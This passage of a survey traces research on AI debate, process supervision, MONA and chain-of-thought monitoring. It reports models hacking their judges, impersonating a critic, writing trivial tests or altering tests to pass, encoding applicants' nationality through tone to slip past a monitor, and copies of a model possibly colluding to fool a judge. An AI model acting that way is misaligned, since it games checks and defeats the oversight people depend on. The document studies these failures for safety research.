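The difference is only about two percentage points. The critic mattered more after the peak. Without one, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to write text that impersonated the judge or the critic, which it did in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the solver's steps. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy levelled off without collapsing.

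Developers could stop training when accuracy peaks on maths problems, because they have an answer key. They have none for the tasks where they would actually want to use debate, such as open-ended research, so they cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall. For those tasks, a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that reaches the same accuracy only briefly.

### The critic hacks the judge

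The main difficulty was that the critic's attacks kept getting longer in early runs, and it won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias in model judges in 2024 and had also imposed word limits. Kenton and colleagues capped the critic's visible text at between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but let it reason privately at any length. They think a critic trained without some such restriction will hack the judge by default.

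Even with the limit, the critic's behaviour was not very reassuring. In one version of the instructions, the researchers asked it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Training overrode this instruction because the critic received more reward for objecting. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about wording and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict.

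In a blog post about the experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic is meant to act like a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so a dishonest critic is acceptable if it makes the solver more accurate. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that a word limit could also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw, which might let a bad solution through. They add that debate works only if both sides try to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge.

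Wells and colleagues had reported similar behaviour in July 2026, in work that Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose further with debate than without it, but the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to call every solution wrong. In longer debates the critic would first agree that a solution looked right, then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

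The solver could improve while the judge got worse, probably because the solver learns from differences in reward. If most solutions lose, a good one can still lose less often than a bad one. It is unclear how long that would continue in a larger run, and these results came from single runs on problems the model could already mostly solve. Using harder problems, Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they left the critic unrestricted.

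### Which part of debate helps

A debate adds a critic, a reward for winning and sometimes further rounds of reply, and some of these may not be useful. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate their effects without training a model. For each of 28 questions, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, then selected those that the judge favoured. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most persuasive criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference.

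This appears to conflict with Google DeepMind's results, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The difference may come from the kind of hacking each method allows. Picking the best of 20 answers to one question can exploit the judge's mistakes on that question. Over a long training run, a solver can learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and the critic has to learn to expose it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such general tricks.

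The judge's ability matters too. Earlier, Elasky and Nakasako found no real benefit from debate with two families of small models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used stronger models and found a benefit in three of five pairings. Their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added maths problems. The table shows how well the judges told right solutions from wrong ones. The measure, macro-F1, averages performance on the two kinds and has a maximum of 1.

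| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
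| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Weaker judges mostly summarised, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Replies after the critic's opening statement made no difference.

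Debate clearly helped in only four of the eight cases when compared with giving the judge the solution alone. The researchers count five because they compare debate with the solution plus its author's defence, which anyone using a judge to set rewards can leave out. Compared with the solution alone, debate made no difference for gpt-oss on maths, and the weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one.

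These critics could also agree with the solver if they thought the solution was right. Julian Michael objected that this was not adversarial debate and sounded more like an elaborate grading system. The Google DeepMind results support his objection, since a critic told to be fair stopped being fair once training rewarded it for winning. A study of untrained critics can show what an honest critic contributes, but not whether a critic would stay honest after training.

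The threshold may also not carry over to training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, debate helped more than it had before, and letting the solver reply to the critic nearly made up for the judge's lost ability. But handicapping a fairly capable model is different from using one that cannot follow the argument. Debate also had an easier baseline to beat, because the solver it was compared with hacked the weakened judge very quickly.

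### People as judges again

All the 2026 training runs used models as judges, but the 2018 proposal was mainly about human judges. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with contested claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single one. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the single adviser contradicted judges who held mainstream beliefs.

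Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological topics and had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that several judges might do better than one, and in this study a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

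Model judges did less well. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could have been due to chance. When similar models discussed a case as a group, those in the minority gave up a correct initial answer more often than an incorrect one.

Human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but their verdicts are still far from a dependable reward. After a debate, they picked the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2023 study suggests that longer debates or trained judges might do better.

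The free-form format may be part of the problem. Barnes and Christiano had found that when nothing forces debaters to break an argument into parts, a dishonest debater could draw attention away from its weak points or deliberately misread its opponent. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far that format can be relied on. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang (2026) had the models work together to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, against 49.2% with standard debate. Jiang's method may be useful, but its adoption would not count as adoption of debate, because the models do not compete to win.

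### Debate's dated record

Debate was never dormant under the 24-month rule. The longest gap in its record is about 16 months, between the report on obfuscated arguments in December 2020 and the first of the Parrish studies in April 2022. In a long interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) in April 2021, Beth Barnes discussed which problems debate could and could not solve. If that counts as analysis, the gap shrinks to about 12 months. Any publication missing from this list would only shorten the gaps. Under a 12-month threshold, debate could have counted as dormant once or twice before the end of 2023.

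Debate stayed active under the rule because people kept analysing the game and testing it on each other. But experiments that trained debaters nearly stopped for about four years, between Kovařík's image classifier in 2019 and Anthropic's experiments in 2023. Someone who counted only those experiments could reasonably say that debate stalled and came back.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Proposal, with the full game and a small experiment | May 2018 |
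| Report on obfuscated arguments | December 2020 |
| Longest gap between publications | December 2020 to April 2022 |
| Return of positive results, and debate training at Anthropic | November 2023 |
| Debate training reduces reward hacking at Google DeepMind | August 2026 |
| Adoption | None established |

The work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind does not count as adoption, because both companies describe it as research. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe plans to reduce the critic's hacking and to try tasks without clear answers, but do not mention using debate to train a released model. A developer could be using it that way without having said so, or could have mentioned it only in a system card. If no developer had done so by December 2026, debate had gone eight years and seven months without adoption, over three years longer than RLHF took under the strict rule.

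## Rewarding reasoning steps instead of final answers

Process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its work, reached documented use in a released model in under two years, while debate has gone more than eight years without any. Process supervision gained its reputation for having failed afterwards, in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first major reasoning model. Researchers kept publishing on it, though mostly for a different purpose from the one its early advocates had in mind.

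### One solution, two rewards

A language model was asked this question: Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day, so how many masks does he use every 2 days? Slightly condensed, its solution ran:

1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so that's 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so that's 6 × 2 = 12 masks.
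3. Final answer: 12.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution that reaches the right answer, 12, even though its second step is nonsense. The paper gives it as an example of what can happen when training rewards only the final answer. Outcome supervision approves the whole solution because the answer is correct, whereas process supervision checks each line.

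| Line | Label under outcome supervision | Label under process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer | 1 | 0 |

The last line is labelled 0 because each label in that paper records whether everything so far is correct. OpenAI's labellers later stopped at the first mistake, so they would have left that line blank.

A muddled sentence about masks does no harm, but the distinction between rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes matters more if a model gets a good result by misleading someone, because outcome supervision would reward the deception too.

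### How a process reward model works

A process reward model (PRM) is a reward model, like the one in RLHF, that learns from labels on single steps. It reads a problem and the first $t$ steps of a solution, then outputs a probability $r_t$ that step $t$ is correct. If the label $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training typically minimises

$$L = -y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

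which is one of several objectives that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe. A PRM that gives a wrong step a 50% chance of being correct has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 4.6. An outcome reward model can have the same design, but its labels come from the final answer.

A PRM can choose among finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them. The model writes many solutions, the PRM scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A common score is the product of the step probabilities. If a PRM gave the three lines of the mask solution 0.98, 0.05 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.03, while a three-line solution with 0.95 on every line would score about 0.86.

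The other use is in training, where the PRM's scores determine what the model learns. Uesato and colleagues had their model write 96 candidates for each step, kept the one their PRM scored highest, and continued from there. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions. Later systems more often use the scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Flaws in the PRM then matter much more, because the model can learn to write steps that only look correct.

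*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some PRMs estimate the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer, rather than judge whether its steps are correct. Such a model would probably score the second mask step highly, since that step already contains the number 12.

### The safety case

The argument for supervising process was originally about safety. Ought, a research group interested in AI for literature reviews, published *The spectrum* in April 2022. The paper starts from the problem that nobody can write down a goal such as avoiding side effects people would dislike if they understood them, so developers have to train on measures that cannot fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. Ought expected that a very capable system would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that were the easiest way to raise its score.

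Ought proposed judging work by whether each part makes sense. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. People could trust an AI system built from small tasks they understand for the same reason, and the system would have no outcome measure to game. Ought also thought the approach would help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, where outcomes arrive too late to train on.

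The idea was older than that. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a forum post, traces it back through Ought and the writer Holden Karnofsky, who said he got it mainly from Paul Christiano.

Ought conceded that developers can almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system on it, and that systems trained this way had beaten structured ones in vision and language. But it expected people to switch to supervising process for high-stakes uses if early advanced systems caused trouble and someone had worked out how to do it by then.

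### DeepMind's comparison on school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested the idea in November 2022 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. The researchers measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model got the final answer wrong, as well as its trace error, the share of solutions with a right answer that contained at least one wrong step. Trace error is closer to what Ought was worried about, since checking the final answer can't catch it.

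| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
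| Imitation, then trained against outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then trained against PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues count training a model to imitate worked solutions as a kind of process supervision. This training produced about as many right answers as rewarding only final answers did, and far fewer of those right answers came from faulty reasoning.

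The last two rows give less reason to pay for step labels. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did as well as the PRM. Its outputs matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise sound steps because that is easier than working out the answer.

They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, bad steps rarely lead to right answers, but manipulating a user can raise the user's reported satisfaction. They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The trace error rates are also noisy. The 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 7.1% if one was enough.

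### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They fine-tuned their models from GPT-4 and took the problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral until they reached a mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

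Most of those solutions reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current PRM. The researchers chose them because they showed where the PRM was mistaken. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The finished PRM chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

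That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM to grade the same solutions for smaller reward models. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. The researchers think DeepMind had found little difference because it collected too few step labels to reveal the advantage.

The paper's best-known claim is that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and process supervision had improved performance. Lightman and colleagues hoped this would lead to wider use. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain".

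The announcement lists as a benefit that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, but no model in the study was trained that way. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the solution-writing model fixed and only compared ways of choosing among its solutions. The 78.2% result shows that a process reward model (PRM) is a good judge of mathematics. Later work would have to test whether a PRM would remain a good judge when a model was trained on its scores, and whether that training would make the model's reasoning safer.

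### Adopted, then rejected

The first documented use in a released model came in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained stepwise reward models and used them to remove training solutions with incorrect intermediate steps. For harder problems, Meta used these models to guide a search for valid solutions, which it added to the fine-tuning data.

Meta's use of a process reward model (PRM) in training Llama 3 counts as adoption even under a fairly strict rule. DeepMind's 2022 method also used a PRM to select steps and then fine-tuned on the result, and Meta's version differs mainly in its search method. However, Meta used this method for only one part of Llama 3's training and did not use the step scores as a reward during reinforcement learning.

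OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Encyclopaedic websites say o1 was produced through process supervision, but they are not the developer's own documentation, so they can't be used to date its adoption.

DeepSeek published its recipe in detail. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a simple program checked the final answers. Each solution's reward $r_i$ was then compared with those of the rest of its group:

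$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones get $A_i = 1.73$ and the others get $-0.58$. Training uses that one number to make every word of a solution more or less likely. The mask solution would have received full credit. The experimental model R1-Zero was trained this way, with a second reward of equal weight for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

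*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why PRMs had not worked as well. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Steps are also hard to check for correctness, because models label them unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, any learned reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek published no figures from its PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how badly they went. The worry about reward hacking is at least consistent with the rest of the report. DeepSeek used a learned model of human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to hacking. But DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, and it cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

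DeepSeek and Ought also disagreed on principle. DeepSeek suspected that human ideas about how to reason would stop a model from discovering better ones, and wanted to leave the reasoning unconstrained. Ought's purpose was to restrict a system to reasoning that people could follow.

R1 also succeeded on the kind of task for which DeepMind had recommended outcome feedback. Mathematics and code have answers that a program can check, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the main reason R1 didn't need a PRM. DeepSeek conceded that checking answers works much less well for open-ended writing. R1's success is therefore weak evidence about the tasks the safety argument was meant for.

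### Step labels without people

Much of the later research tried to remove the cost of human labels. A popular method, introduced by a 2023 system called Math-Shepherd, is to stop a solution after step $t$, have a model finish it $K$ times, and count how often it gets the right answer:

$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

According to *MM-PRM* (2025), a reasoning step is probably reliable if continuations from it often succeed. A developer can therefore label steps in bulk without anyone having to read them.

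But this changes what the labels mean. After the second mask step, the number 12 is already written, so nearly every continuation would give it as the answer, and the nonsensical step would score close to 1. Labels made this way can help raise a model's scores by showing it which steps tend to lead to correct answers, but they can miss the errors that process supervision was supposed to catch.

Formal proof checkers can label reasoning steps without relying on the final answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each line of a proof, to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary English. These labels are only available for reasoning that can be expressed in Lean.

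DeepSeek moved partway back toward process supervision. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), published ten months after R1, it trained one model, the verifier, to find faults in mathematical proofs and rewarded another for writing proofs that passed verification. A further check reduced the number of nonexistent faults the verifier reported. This resembles process supervision but doesn't strictly qualify, because the verifier grades a whole proof instead of each step. DeepSeek was nonetheless using a learned model to reward reasoning, which it had avoided for R1. It had little else to reward because a proof has no final answer to look up.

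### Rewards for agents

Step rewards returned most strongly in the training of agents, which use tools and may take hundreds of actions before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. A single reward at the end says very little about which actions helped. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a model judge each action by what happened next, and adds its verdicts to the final result. The reward for a step is

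$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where $o$ is the outcome reward and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are independent verdicts on that step.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested process rewards on agents that analyse data. The agent trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, beating an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, by which time it had settled into a narrow range of behaviour, while the agent with process rewards kept trying more varied approaches and continued to improve.

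*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes attempts at a hard programming task by four successive versions of a model. The first three failed, so an outcome reward could not tell them apart, but they had completed 2 of 8, 4 of 7 and 5 of 6 stages, respectively. The fourth version solved the task. This is a single example that the researchers picked to illustrate their method, but it shows how a model could learn from stage scores when the outcome rewards are identical.

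Good step rewards are harder to get in realistic work. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined a method that compares different actions taken from the same situation. The method improved individual moves in FrozenLake, a simple grid game where situations recur constantly. Situations seldom recurred in a coding task, and the trained model's individual actions there were not consistently better than the original model's.

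Step rewards can also destabilise training when used alone. *PRPO* (2026) attributes this to comparing each reward with an average. If the average is 0.95, a good step that scores 0.90 counts as below average, and training discourages it. Accurate rewards don't fix this, so *PRPO* combines step rewards with the outcome. *AREX* (2026), which trains a research agent, likewise uses step rewards as a small adjustment and keeps the correctness of the final answer as the main objective.

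At least one developer has documented using step rewards in the reinforcement learning of a released model. In *Forge*, the Chinese company MiniMax describes training M2.5, which came out in February 2026, with a process reward that penalises behaviour such as mixing languages or making particular errors with tools. MiniMax says it aimed to work out which parts of a very long task deserved credit, and it does not present the reward as a safety measure.

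These penalties concern the form of a step more than its soundness. The mask solution is in one language and uses no tools, so it would pass. DeepSeek gave R1 a similar reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, but calculated it over the whole chain of thought. The reward made R1 easier to read but slightly less accurate, and DeepSeek kept it.

### Approving plans without rewarding their results

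The safety argument returned separately, in the same month as the R1 report. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to stop agents from learning reward hacks that take several steps to set up.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that increase its current reward plus everything it can expect to earn later. An early action that corrupts a later evaluation therefore pays. MONA trains the agent on the current step alone, using the sum

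$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

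The second experiment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The ordinary model conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about the English applicant's. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

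The hacking was prevented by stopping rewards for later steps from influencing earlier ones. Step-level feedback wasn't enough by itself, since both models in each experiment received the same rewards for each step. This counts against Lightman and colleagues' claim that process supervision is inherently safer, at least when developers combine it with outcome rewards as *OpenClaw-RL* does. An action that helps an agent cheat at the end still gets credit for the final result.

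The source of the approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome, the trained model went back to encoding nationality. The same objection rules out step labels based on sampled continuations, which are the cheapest kind.

MONA can't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing code that returns the expected test outputs. An agent trained with MONA also can't easily learn a brilliant plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think current risks are too limited to justify the likely loss of performance. They want it ready for systems whose strategies people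 can no longer evaluate. Until then, MONA has an ordinary, positive alignment tax, and companies have little commercial reason to use it.

### The dated record of process supervision

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ought's safety case | April 2022 |
| DeepMind's comparison, with a full training method | November 2022 |
| OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* | May 2023 |
| Meta documents stepwise reward models in Llama 3's training | July 2024 |
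| DeepSeek reports PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt; Google DeepMind proposes MONA | January 2025 |
| MiniMax releases M2.5, trained with step penalties | February 2026 |
| Adoption of MONA | None established |

The best proposal date is November 2022, when DeepMind published a paper that another team could have followed. Ought's earlier essay explained why to supervise process, but only roughly how to divide up the work. The lag from DeepMind's paper to Llama 3 is one year and eight months, or two years and three months if counted from Ought's essay. If only step rewards used directly in reinforcement learning count, the lag runs from DeepMind's paper to M2.5 and is three years and three months, though M2.5's reward mostly checks formatting and tool use.

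Process supervision was never dormant under the 24-month rule. The longest gap in the table before adoption is 14 months, and Math-Shepherd appeared during it. DeepSeek's verdict did not lead to a gap either, since *MM-PRM* appeared four months later. Only one use of the technique stalled, in one influential line of models, half a year after Meta had adopted a different use.

Step rewards have returned mainly as a way to get better scores. The agent papers judge them by how many tasks get done, and MiniMax adopted them to make training more efficient. Their use for safety has returned only in research. If MONA counts as a technique in its own right, it had gone one year and eleven months without adoption by December 2026. If it is the original safety proposal under a new name, as *Thoughts on process-based supervision* suggests, that period was four years and eight months, counted from Ought's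 essay.

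## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

In reasoning monitoring, a person or a second model reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike process supervision, which rewards a model for reasoning well, monitoring need not reward or punish the reasoning. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. It writes that the real fix is hard and that changing the tests would be quicker, then submits several hundred lines of edits. A reviewer who reads the chain of thought can see that the agent meant to cheat, instead of having to find the altered test among the edits and guess why the agent changed it.

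Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model writing out its reasoning, and on that reasoning being related to what the model then does. Neither was a safe assumption when the idea first appeared in 2022. By September 2026, OpenAI was using this kind of monitoring on its most capable models.

### The 2022 proposal

Researchers had recently found that language models did better at mathematics and logic when prompted to work step by step. In a forum post on 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed using those steps for safety, and called the approach externalised reasoning oversight. The approach, for which she set three conditions, would let developers object to how a model reached an answer as well as to the answer itself.

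The first was a way to test whether the reasoning is authentic. She defined authenticity loosely, as whatever people need in order to trust that no reasoning they disapprove of could go undetected. People can edit a chain of thought, so they can change the text and see whether the answer changes.

The second was a model that passes such tests. Lanham suggested using a network with fewer layers, which can do less computation internally and has to rely more on what it writes. Another idea was to train a model so that a second network could not predict the final answer from the model's internal states while the model was still reasoning.

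The third was the oversight itself. An automated tool, possibly simpler than the model it monitored, could scan the reasoning before the model acted, block the action and raise an alarm. Or developers could fine-tune the model on human approval of its reasoning, though Lanham warned that this fine-tuning might lead the model to obscure its reasoning instead of improving it.

Readers raised several objections to Lanham's proposal. One thought that the first condition contained the whole difficulty of interpretability, so the proposal might not have made the problem any easier. Another predicted that if developers trained a model on whether its conclusions were correct, its reasoning would drift from ordinary human language, because the model would gain by packing more into each word. A reader from Ought thought the proposal closely resembled that group's work on supervising process, but pointed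 out that Ought avoided training the whole reasoning process on results, while Lanham left that possibility open.

The most basic objection came from a reader who argued that an AI system might harm people without ever considering them, so a monitor would find nothing to flag in its reasoning. Similarly, the reader said, people have driven most extinct species to extinction by changing their environment for other reasons. Lanham's proposal was aimed at reasoning that people would reject if they saw it, such as planning to deceive someone or to gain power, and she accepted that it would not address other kinds of failure.

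### Anthropic's faithfulness tests

Lanham went on to work on the first condition at Anthropic. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), which she published with colleagues, tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. The model reasoned step by step before answering questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers then interfered with the reasoning in four ways.

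| Test | What the researchers did | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer | Whether the model had settled on its answer beforehand |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | Whether the model uses the steps it has written |
| Filler tokens | Replaced the reasoning with a row of dots | Whether extra processing time alone explains the benefit |
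| Paraphrasing | Reworded the reasoning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |

The filler and paraphrasing results were encouraging, because filler dots did not raise accuracy as real reasoning did, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. But results on the first two tests varied widely by benchmark. On three of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, so most of what it wrote there was justification after the fact. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

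How much reasoning improved accuracy on a benchmark was only weakly related to how much the model relied on that reasoning. The researchers offered two explanations for why reasoning was most faithful on AQuA and the logic benchmark LogiQA. One is that both involve logical deduction, so the answer visibly has to follow from the steps. The other is that the model did poorly on both without written reasoning, so it may have needed the text. The second explanation fits better with their finding that, on most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did.

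That was bad news for a safety method meant for increasingly capable models, though the tests may not have measured faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) gives the main objection, which is that apparent unfaithfulness may reflect a model's ability to solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Such a model will give the same answer when someone deletes its reasoning, so the test will mark the reasoning as unfaithful even if it described the solution correctly.

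Different tests can also disagree about the same piece of text. A common alternative to Anthropic's method is to slip a hint into the question and see whether the model admits to using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took cases that failed this test and applied a version of the filler test to them, replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer with its reasoning and $\hat{y}_{\text{dots}}$ its answer with the dots, the score is

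$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{dots}} \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of 1 means the answer depended on the reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning can be faithful in this sense without mentioning the hint.

### The silent year

In December 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed "Anthropic: externalised reasoning oversight" among the agendas without public outputs that year. The same edition listed "Faithful CoT through separation and paraphrasing" as active, with a 2024 output, an estimated one full-time researcher and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as the contact. This second agenda aimed to keep a model's chain of thought free of training pressure to hide things, so that people could use it to catch misalignment. That is close to Lanham's second condition. The critique of Anthropic's faithfulness measure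 had also come out in February 2024. So the label was accurate about Anthropic's public record, but not about the technique as a whole, which others were still working on.

A year later, the 2025 edition listed chain-of-thought monitoring as an active area, with researchers at several organisations. The two editions differ partly because the search was more thorough the second time, but the models had also changed.

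In 2022, a model wrote out a chain of thought when a user asked for one, and it could often do nearly as well without it. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 made long written reasoning part of how a leading model worked. OpenAI expected this change well before outsiders did. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first internal results that made the company confident it could scale up training for this kind of reasoning to mid-2023. Anthropic was publishing its tests of the older, prompted kind of reasoning at about the same time.

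Reasoning models produced far more text for monitors to read. Developers also had a stronger reason to read it, because the same models were starting to work as agents that edit code and run commands. OpenAI's system card for o1-preview already reported an experiment in scanning the model's reasoning for deception.

### Reading the reasoning without grading it

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the study that did most to establish the method. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to make tests pass without writing working code, and this was often explicit in its chain of thought. A monitor based on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when given the reasoning, compared with 60% when given only the model's actions and outputs.

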